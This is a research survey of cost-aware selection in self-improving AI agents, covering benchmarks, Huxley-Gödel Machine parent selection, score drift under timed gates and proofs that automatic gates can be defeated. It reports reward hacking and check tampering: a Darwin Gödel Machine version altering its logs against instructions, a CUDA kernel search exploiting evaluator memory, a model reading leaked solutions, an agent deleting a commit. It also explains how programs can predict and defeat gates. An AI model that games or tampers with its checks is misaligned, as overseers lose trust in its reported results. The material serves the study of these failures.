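Lower effort also means fewer checks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checking steps at its lowest setting and 12.3 at its highest, on tasks it passed at both. The extra checks therefore didn't change the result on those tasks. Checking also doesn't always prevent mistakes. In one task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that it should have kept, while its lower-effort run passed.

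Whether a saving looks harmless depends on the tasks in the test. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave an agent the same programming problem in eleven versions. From the raw bug report, the agent solved it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Across the ten more structured descriptions, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. In a loop that tested only structured descriptions, low effort would appear not to reduce quality. If the loop then switched the agent to low effort, users who write vague bug reports would get an agent that fails about half the time.

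Dropping context also has mixed effects. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that kept their earlier reasoning with agents that discarded it. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, discarding reasoning lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points without clearly reducing cost. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated laboratory, it made three of four models 1.7 to 1.9 times as expensive to run, with no clear change in success. Discarding reasoning was cheaper when the provider processed the whole text afresh at each call, but more expensive when the provider reused earlier computation. Whether an edit passes a cost gate can therefore depend on the provider.

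Quantisation lowers numerical precision by storing each of the model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter. It also rounds every weight, which slightly shifts the probabilities of nearly all outputs. A benchmark average can stay the same while answers change in rare situations, so a developer has to test dangerous requests directly to know whether the model still refuses them.

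Shorter reasoning may reduce some bad behaviour. In the original SWE-bench Pro environment, GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit that contained the reference solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. In the original environment, a loop that selected for success rate would have counted fewer looked-up answers as lower quality, and might have rejected the low-effort setting even though it was cheaper and the model looked up the solution less often.

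A penalty on tokens can make a model's reasoning harder to read, because abbreviations and skipped steps use fewer tokens than full sentences. People who check the reasoning for cheating need to be able to follow it, but neither the cost nor the test score reflects whether they can. Even a loop that only edits prompts could produce this effect by keeping an instruction to think in shorthand.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

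A well-known failure of selection for speed came from Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to turn code written in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, into faster GPU kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) describes the company's announcement and its later admission.

Outside users could not reproduce the speed-ups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the code. By 24 February, Sakana had acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

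*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an exploit of this kind. The evaluator first runs the original program, which leaves the correct result in the GPU's memory. The candidate kernel then does nothing. If the evaluator reads the candidate's output from the same region of memory, it finds the correct result and passes the kernel. A kernel that does the computation can't be faster than one that does nothing, so a loop that ranks kernels by speed will put this one first.

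One advantage of speed over a benchmark score is that physics limits it. A kernel that has to move 3 gigabytes of data on a GPU whose memory can transfer 3 terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond, so a gate can reject any candidate with a reported time of 10 microseconds. The Stanford lab likewise advises developers to check whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. Such checks catch impossible results, but not a kernel that cheats for a believable gain. They also miss much of the reward hacking that *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured, in which agents improved an easy-to-measure proxy without improving the true objective.

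### Cost as objective, weighted term or budget

A loop can minimise cost, subtract it from the score or hold it fixed. Minimising it requires a quality floor, since the cheapest program is one that does nothing. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which gives agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 programs, uses the reward

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is the new running time, B the original one, and C is 1 if the program passes the final correctness checks and 0 if it doesn't. A correct program that takes half the time gets 0.5, and an incorrect one gets nothing, however fast it is.

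The floor is itself a proxy, because it applies to a measured score and not to the true success rate. Suppose a loop requires 85 correct answers on 100 tasks, and a cheap candidate's true success rate is 82%. That candidate will reach the floor by luck about 26% of the time. If the loop tries ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. The floor also protects only what the test measures, so the loop can still cut costs by making the system worse at anything the test leaves out.

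With a weighted sum, a candidate can lose quality openly and still win. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used one for SICA, an agent that edits its own harness. The best version so far writes the next change, and "best" means the highest utility:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. Saving $1 per problem adds 0.025 to utility, as much as raising the score by five percentage points. With these weights, a solved problem is worth $20 and a minute saved is worth $2.

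Those prices can determine which version is selected. SICA's iteration 14 solved 53% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44% for iteration 12, and also did better on two of the other three benchmarks. But it cost $2.20 per problem instead of $1.58 and took 117 seconds instead of 104. If the four benchmarks count equally and timeouts are ignored, iteration 12 has the higher utility, at 0.670 against 0.657. The order reverses once a solved problem is worth more than about $39, which seems low for a bug fix in software that people use.

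The same formula gives 0.5 to an agent that instantly submits an empty answer at no cost, while the starting agent's utility was only about 0.59. Over 15 iterations, however, SICA's score on the SWE-bench sample rose from 17% to 51%, and its average cost fell only from $1.91 to $1.70. The weights allowed a much worse result, but the changes the agent proposed mostly improved its tools.

Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain regularity conditions, any system selected by putting prices on errors and delay can also be selected by setting limits on them, and vice versa. This equivalence can fail when there are only a few candidates. Suppose three candidates score 60%, 68% and 80%, and cost $1, $2 and $3. In a weighted sum of score and cost, the second beats the first only if a dollar is worth less than 8 points, and beats the third only if a dollar is worth more than 12. No weight can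 therefore select the second candidate, although it has the highest score within a budget of $2.

Unlike a ranking, which uses only the order of scores, a weighted sum also depends on the distances between them. Leaked answers can distort those distances without changing the order. When Zhu removed the six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated price of extra capability fell by about half in two of three analyses.

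A fixed budget avoids trading quality for savings. Every candidate has the same budget, and the loop keeps the one with the best score. Autoresearch does this with its five-minute runs, and AIDE² also has a fixed budget. No candidate can score higher by exceeding the budget, and using less of it doesn't improve a candidate's chance of selection. The developer doesn't have to decide how many points a dollar is worth, but does have to choose a budget close to what the system will have in use, because the best candidate under one budget, such as five minutes, may not be the best under a larger one.

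Whether a budget is set in tokens or dollars affects what candidates cut. In the low-effort runs of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, text that the provider had already processed and stored made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill, while newly generated text made up 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. A token limit therefore pushes candidates to keep less text in context, while a dollar limit pushes them to generate less reasoning and output.

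## What happens when the choice is repeated many times

A self-modification loop builds each change on a version it kept earlier, so a poor choice affects every later round. The agent with the best score today may be a poor starting point for further changes. A series of changes can also make a system steadily worse even though each one raised its measured score.

### The best scorer as a parent

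The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents because Zhang and colleagues assume that better coders are also better at changing their own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, arguing that a high-scoring agent may have unproductive descendants, while a weaker one may start a line that eventually scores higher. For example, a harness full of special cases may pass many tests but be hard to edit.

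Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. Wang and colleagues define the "clade metaproductivity" (CMP) of an agent a as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum over every a′ in the final clade of a

Here U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent a′ solves, and E averages over the ways the rest of the search could go. (This form assumes that the search picks its final agent by U.)

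Wang and colleagues prove that a program which knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while searching for proofs uses none. The result holds because CMP, like Schmidhuber's utility comparison, includes the value of later improvements. But the utility is the benchmark score, so even a program that knew the true CMP would select only for performance on the benchmark.

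### An estimate from the whole family

Nobody can know the true CMP during a search, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose a search has produced two agents with two children each, and has tested all six on 20 tasks:

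| | Own passes | First child | Second child | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 8 | 8 | 28/60 = 0.47 |
| Agent B | 10 | 14 | 15 | 39/60 = 0.65 |

A is the better parent if we compare their own scores (0.60 against 0.50), but B is better if we compare their pooled rates. The pooled rates are stronger evidence. With 20 tests each, A's 10-point lead is only about two-thirds of its standard error, so it could easily be luck, while B's lead in the pooled rate is about twice its standard error.

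HGM doesn't simply modify the agent with the highest pooled rate. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta( τ(1 + passes in the clade), τ(1 + failures in the clade) )

and modifies the agent with the highest draw, a method known as Thompson sampling. The draws centre near the pooled rate and vary less when there are more results behind it. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which narrows the draws further and makes the search less exploratory. At the start, B's draw would beat A's about 98% of the time. If the draws used only each agent's own results, A's would win about 73% of the time. The children take part in the draw too. A childless agent is a clade of one, so B's second child has the highest rate of all six, at 0.75.

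HGM also separates testing from modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA test each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately. HGM instead runs one task at a time and chooses which agent to test next using a similar draw, based on each agent's own results. It adds a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of agents so far, where N is the number of tests run. After 800 tests, there are about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each.

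Promising agents get more of these tests, so they count for more in the pooled rate. If B's second child took 40 more tests and passed 30, B's pooled rate would rise from 0.65 to 0.69. This brings the pooled rate closer to the best score in the clade, which is what CMP measures, but it is still too low for a clade with one excellent agent and many mediocre ones.

Running tests in parallel introduced a bias. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so agents with few results looked better than they were. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates fell quickly. They found that the bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests per agent, but in a run of 800 tests, at most 16 agents can have that many.

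### How well the pooled rate predicts

Wang and colleagues compared the predictors using finished searches. They found the highest score among each agent's descendants, then calculated how closely that score correlated with the measure each method uses to choose parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that measure is the agent's own benchmark score.

HGM's predictor is the pooled rate, but that rate normally includes the score it has to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contains its best descendant. In the example, B's best descendant scores 0.75, and the prediction for B uses only the other child, which scores 0.70.

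| Method | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted columns, predictions based on more tests count for more. HGM has the highest correlation in every column, but its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. The other correlations are all positive, so an agent's own score gives some indication of how well its descendants will perform.

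SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the same predictor but have different correlations, which suggests that each method's correlations were measured on the agents from its own search. HGM's correlations may also partly reflect how it searches, because it gives the most descendants to the agents it rates highly, and an agent with more descendants is more likely to have one that scores high by luck.

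Wang and colleagues also compared the agents that the three methods produced. Each method started from the same agent, which solved 24 of 60 tasks (40%) from SWE-bench Verified, and had a budget of 800 tests. HGM's final agent solved 34 tasks (56.67%), the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.33%) and SICA's solved 30 (50%). A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. SICA also didn't use its whole budget, because after 360 tests its prompts kept exceeding the model's context window.

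The saving in computing time is clearer. HGM used 517 CPU-hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. Some of this saving probably comes from HGM's parallel scheduling, which keeps processors busy, rather than from better choices of parent.

In a longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues also tested the first and final agents on SWE-bench Lite, a similar set, leaving out the tasks the two sets share. The first agent scored 34.8% and the final one 40.1%, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over to unseen tasks of the same kind.

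### Errors that a family shares

The pooled rate is computed from the same benchmark as the individual scores. Pooling averages out luck that affects each agent separately, but it can't remove an error that agents inherit. Suppose a change exploits a weakness in the tests and raises an agent's pass rate by ten points. Its descendants keep the change, so their scores and the pooled rate are all ten points too high, however many results are pooled. HGM will then choose parents from this line more often.

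Another team's results show that the size of the gain can depend heavily on the benchmark. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, ran HGM with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot. They then tried the agent developed on Polyglot on other benchmarks. It solved 13.3% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the agent it started from. A drop of this size could be chance, but the 27-point gain on Polyglot had brought no gain on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, the agent gained only 1.6 points.

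Liu and colleagues' system keeps HGM's rule for choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence when it writes a change. The agent may see its own attempts at two tasks, or its own and another agent's attempts at the same task, rather than a single failed attempt. The agent that this system developed on Polyglot reached 93.2% there and gained 10 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Both systems chose parents the same way, so the difference probably comes from the better-informed changes. However, Liu and colleagues were able to do few repeated runs, so they don't know how much these results would vary.

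### Changing the procedure that proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the prompt that guides o1's suggestions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the procedure that proposes changes editable too. Their program has two parts, a task agent that solves the tasks and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent receives only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The evaluator, the tasks and the language model stay fixed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents does too.

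This matters most outside coding, where a task score says little about the ability to modify code. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't thereby become a better programmer. *Hyperagents* therefore introduces a separate measure of the ability to improve, called improvement@k or imp@k:

imp@k = test score of the best of k new task agents − test score of the starting task agent

A single fixed meta agent produces all k task agents from the starting agent and its descendants. In domains with separate validation tasks, performance on those tasks determines which new agent counts as the best.

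Zhang, Zhao and colleagues first developed agents on two domains: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. They then moved them to a new domain, marking solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. To find out which part of the program mattered, they also moved the task agent and the meta agent separately, with five runs in each condition:

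| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so these runs had improved the ability to make improvements as well as to do the tasks. The AIDE² developers also tested whether a better agent is also better at making improvements.

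The gain of 0.63 partly reflects a low starting point. The starting task agents scored zero or close to it, the original one because its answers weren't in the required format. There are only four possible marks, so an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.25. But 0.63 is close to the 0.67 scored by a marking program people had designed for this task, so the meta agent did more than fix the format.

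The advantage was also much smaller in a longer search. When the meta agent could keep changing itself for 200 rounds, runs that began with a developed agent reached 0.64 and runs that began with the original reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting with a developed agent seems to have made progress faster without clearly raising the score reached.

The developed meta agents had acquired general tools for managing a search, such as a record of scores across rounds and a file of notes. In one run, the notes record that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The meta agent responded by writing stricter criteria for rejection.

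Measuring imp@50 takes 50 modifications and the tests that go with them, which is too expensive for judging every candidate in a loop. To choose which agents to transfer, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper "growth score" based on results they already had:

G(i) = average over the descendants j of agent i of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of modifications between i and j, so later improvements count for less. The method requires at least three descendants, which agents A and B do not have, but the formula would give −0.12 for A and 0.135 for B. Unlike the pooled rate, the formula subtracts the agent's own score. An agent that scored badly through bad luck can therefore look like a good ancestor, because its descendants will probably score higher even if they are no better.

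In another experiment, the system could also rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which was random at the start. It reinvented well-known search methods, and its average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### Falling behind while every score rises

Pooled rates and growth scores help a loop find a line of agents whose scores keep rising, but performance on the true objective may be falling. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that this drift can happen even when the measurements contain no error. The paper's main theorems concern the limits of automatic gates when programs may run forever, but the drift result applies even to an ordinary benchmark with a time limit.

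A program's timed score is the number of tasks it answers correctly within T steps. Its true score is the number it answers correctly, however long it takes. The gate accepts a change exactly when the change raises the timed score.

Take 2k tasks, numbered from 0 to 2k − 1, and let T be long enough for a program to read a task and answer it. For each i from 0 to k, program pᵢ does the following with task x:

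- If x < i, it answers correctly at once.
- If i ≤ x < 2k − i, it waits for T + 1 steps and then answers correctly.
- If x ≥ 2k − i, it answers wrongly.

Program pᵢ therefore gives i fast correct answers, 2k − 2i slow correct answers and i wrong answers. Its timed score is i, and its true score is i + (2k − 2i) = 2k − i. The gate accepts each step from pᵢ to pᵢ₊₁ because the step raises the timed score by one, even though it lowers the true score by one. After k rounds, the timed score has risen from 0 to k and the true score has fallen from 2k to k, which completes the proof.

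With six tasks, k is 3:

| Round | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

In each round, the program gets faster at one task and becomes unable to solve another. The gate doesn't detect this failure, because the program's earlier answer to that task was slow and already counted as a failure. No program in the chain tries to deceive the gate. Repeating the tests would not help, because no result depends on luck.

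Judging a program by its descendants doesn't help either. If each program in the table is the child of the one before, the first program's growth score, based on timed results, is about 0.11. This score makes it look like a good ancestor, although all its descendants solve fewer tasks than it does.

The proof shows that such a chain exists, not that a real loop is likely to follow one. A loop might instead find changes that speed up one task without making the answer to another wrong, but these would not get a higher timed score than changes that do. A program with one fast and five slow answers, all correct, gets the same timed score as the program in round 1, which has one fast answer, four slow ones and a wrong one.

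This kind of drift also has a limit. The true score can never be lower than the timed score, because every correct answer given within the time limit counts toward both. A program that passes five of the six tasks in time must have a true score of at least five. The danger is therefore greatest when timed scores are low and many correct answers come too late. If a test gives credit for wrong answers, this limit does not apply, because the true score can be lower than the test score.

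A time limit can eliminate stronger agents that need more time. Wang and colleagues stopped each agent after one hour when comparing the three methods, but raised the limit to five hours for the longer HGM run to reduce this risk. They don't report how often the one-hour limit had rejected such an agent.

### Checking with a longer time limit

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds, so that the loop stays fast, and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In the example, the scores would be 6, 5, 4 and 3 under a limit long enough to include the slow answers. A developer who had kept the earlier versions could then return to the first program.

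The interval between checks determines how much true score the loop can lose before anyone notices. In the example, a check after every second round would find a loss of two tasks. But a single change can do more damage than in this proof. A program that speeds up one slow task and breaks two others still passes the gate, and its true score falls by two. Frequent long checks find such losses sooner but use up much of the time the short limit saves.

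The larger time limit also has to be long enough, since a check that allows one hour won't detect that the system has lost the ability to do tasks that take two. Running the same benchmark for longer also won't detect effects that its tests don't measure, such as a change that makes code harder to maintain.

Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow when the source of the changes adapts to the schedule of checks. For example, if every tenth round had a longer limit, a system that learned this could preserve its slow abilities for that round and neglect them in between. They also leave open which further restrictions would control drift without preventing useful progress.

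## When the system can predict or change its own evaluator

A system that learned the schedule of the long checks could predict its gate's next decision and tailor its changes to it. Some systems can also edit the gate or the records the gate uses. An agent that judges its own changes may also be able to edit the goal it judges them by. Preventing one of these does not prevent the others, because a system may be able to predict a gate it cannot edit, and an agent can change its goal without changing the gate.

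### A program that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues prove that a program which can predict the gate can defeat any fully automatic gate, provided that programs may run for as long as they like. They treat each version of a system as a program. The gate V is a program too. It receives the incumbent p and a candidate q, and it must always stop with an answer, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. J is the true score, which may be impossible to calculate. A designer would like the gate to have two properties:

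- Soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts only improvements.
- Completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate accepts every improvement.

No gate has both, even when the true score is very simple. Let J be 1 for a program that, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let J be 0 for every other program. Suppose that a sound and complete gate V exists, and let the incumbent p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following with the input 0:

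1. It runs V(p, q), the gate's decision about q itself.
2. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted a program no better than the incumbent, so it is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete. Since V always stops with one of these answers, the gate cannot be both sound and complete.

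The program q has to apply the gate to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is possible. For any mechanical way f of turning one program text into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns a text e into a program that runs V(p, e) and outputs the opposite. A coding agent doesn't need the theorem, because it can read its own files. If its repository contained a copy of the automatic reviewer, its code could run the reviewer on itself and skip its error checks whenever the answer was "accept".

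A better benchmark would not prevent this failure, because it can occur even when the gate in the proof is designed to track the true score itself rather than a proxy.

For a single gate, the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. By that theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property, because J depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. The new proof adds a concrete program on which the gate fails.

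It also extends to an easier task that Rice's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose that instead of judging every candidate, the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, and it may read the code that generates the list. Let the first entry be a program q that outputs 0 if the gate picks q and 1 if it doesn't, and let the other entries be copies of the incumbent. If the gate picks q or a copy of the incumbent, it has not picked an improvement. If it picks nothing, q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

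### Random, hidden and changing gates

No gate that tosses coins can always stop and be wrong with a probability of at most 1/3 for every candidate, even though q can't know how the coins will fall. Suppose such a gate existed. For any given pair of programs it could toss only finitely many coins, so an ordinary program could run it on every possible sequence of tosses (eight runs for three tosses) and accept the candidate if the gate accepts it in at least half of them. A real improvement would pass in at least two thirds of the sequences and any other candidate in at most one third, so the ordinary program would never be wrong. It would then be a sound and complete gate without randomness, and no such gate exists.

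Hiding the gate's code makes an attack harder but doesn't make the gate correct. A program that defeats the gate still exists, but whoever writes the candidates can't construct it without knowing that code. The gate may also not stay secret. Moser and colleagues note that the proposing system can learn what the gate will do by querying the reviewer, tracking which earlier changes passed, or reading the reviewer's comments and scores. Some loops, such as STOP, don't hide the criterion at all.

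A gate that changes its behaviour over time has the same weakness, because for every state it can be in, some program defeats it in that state. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always returns the same answer for the same input. How well people judge changes is therefore a separate question.

### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the gate limits how long programs may run and how many it considers. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p stops within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate runs the incumbent for at most T steps. It then takes up to B proposals one at a time, limits how long the system may take to generate each one, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first proposal with a higher J_T than the incumbent, or nothing if there is none. This procedure always stops, picks only improvements in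 J_T, and finds an improvement if the system generates one within these limits. The limits don't have to be constants, but the gate must be able to calculate them beforehand.

The program q, which does the opposite, now runs out of time. To find out what the gate will decide, q has to carry out the gate's test, which includes running q until it stops or has used T steps. But q can't stop before this run ends, so the run takes all T steps and q exceeds the limit before it can output anything. Its limited score is therefore 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

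All this holds only for the limited score. A program that does well for T steps and badly afterwards still passes, and the drift described in the previous section can occur even with such a gate.

The guarantee also requires the gate to calculate the limited score exactly, which is hard for agents that interact with an environment. Moser and colleagues show that this is possible in principle if there are finitely many actions and observations, the number of steps is fixed, the agent's computation at each step is limited, and the gate can calculate exact probabilities and rewards. But if the environment can respond in ten ways at each of 20 steps, the gate may have to evaluate 10²⁰ histories. A real benchmark runs only a small sample of them, so a gate can again accept a candidate that was merely lucky.

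### How much the impossibility result matters

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every gate fails on some program, but not that a loop is likely to produce that program, and Moser and colleagues don't claim that any existing system is broken. A gate can meet either guarantee alone trivially, since it is sound if it rejects everything and complete if it accepts everything. For safety, the useful question is how many improvements a sound gate must reject.

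A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is sound if its proof system is, but it has to reject some real improvements. Suppose the incumbent searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The candidate outputs 1 without searching. If the conjecture is true, the incumbent searches forever and scores 0, so the candidate is an improvement. The gate can't accept the candidate until somebody proves the conjecture, even though the candidate can't be worse than the incumbent.

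The proof gate misses infinitely many improvements of this kind. A program could work through all possible proofs and list every pair of programs for which a proof of improvement exists. But no program can list every pair in which the candidate is better, because it would have to recognise every incumbent that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could produce that impossible list by adding the missing pairs to the list of provable ones.

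More computing power doesn't help, since the argument already allows unlimited time for finding proofs. The gate would miss infinitely many useful changes, but the theorem doesn't establish what share of all useful changes these are. In practice, the lack of usable axioms for a language model's behaviour is probably a bigger obstacle than this theorem.

Proof works better for narrower claims. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon written in Lean, a language in which a program and proofs about it can be checked together. If an edit breaks a proved property, the harness doesn't build. One such property is that an agent can't create a sub-agent with more authority than its own. Another is that file tools can't name a path that leads outside the agent's own directories, although this proof covers only the text of the path, so the harness has to check links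 between directories while it runs. Such proofs limit what a changed agent may do, but finding out whether the change improves the agent still requires measurement.

### The check that the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, but in one experiment it could edit something its evaluator relied on.

The experiment began with a fault in the agents. When the context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that tests had passed, although it had never run them. According to Sakana AI, the invented log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

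Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 150 rounds with a new selection criterion, a score for avoiding such false claims. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point if the log contained no invented tool use, and only then a second point if it had used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. They considered three tasks enough because an agent that invents tool results on one task is likely to do so on others.

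The best legitimate version scored 1.67. The modifications leading to it first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result when the agent had not run the tool. Another version reached the full 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It changed the agent's records so that the check no longer found what it was designed to detect, although the instructions forbade this change. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen this one over the legitimate one.

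The developers hid the check from the agent while it modified itself. Zhang and colleagues found that versions more often improved the score without solving the problem when the agent could see the check. Hiding it helped, but some versions still did this. The developers discovered what had happened because the archive keeps a readable record of every change.

This is one experiment with an unusual criterion, so it doesn't show how often ordinary runs go wrong in this way. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to look for tampering in published runs of five systems. The model flagged tampering in all five, including in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. In a test, however, it had found only 74.9% of planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits.

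The check's code was intact when it gave the false result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information it receives. The Darwin Gödel Machine's case is the second type. Write-protecting the check would not have prevented it, because the agent under test produced the log. The fake C compiler in the SpecBench experiment exploited a weakness in tests that ran as intended on its real output, so it involved neither type of tampering.

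### Three agents that can change their goals

An agent that chooses its own modifications could also change the goal it uses to choose them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask when it would want to. In their model, the agent chooses any utility function for its next step each time it acts. No real agent has this much freedom, but if this agent makes only harmless changes, an agent with fewer options will too.

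The agent picks the action with the highest expected value

E[ u(h₁) + γ u(h₂) + γ² u(h₃) + … ]

where hₖ is everything that has happened up to the k-th step from now, u(hₖ) is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later utility count for less. Once the agent can change itself, this formula is ambiguous. The u could be the present utility function or the one the agent will have at that step, and the predicted history could take the change in the agent's behaviour into account or ignore it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that resolve the ambiguity in different ways:

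- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and predicts that it will go on acting as it would without the change.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how the changed version will act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step on average while it tries to win, and would earn 0.1 by the original measure after the replacement, when it no longer has a reason to play well. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility per step is worth ten times that amount in total. Counting from the step after the decision, the three agents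 calculate:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is always an optimal choice. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving its new utility, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. This holds because a successor that would act worse in some possible situation has a lower value by the present utility function, so an optimal agent doesn't choose it.

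The ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent exactly when the agent predicts the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. The Gödel machine meets this condition because it judges rewrites by its old utility function. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine the same idea for reinforcement learning under the name "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function).

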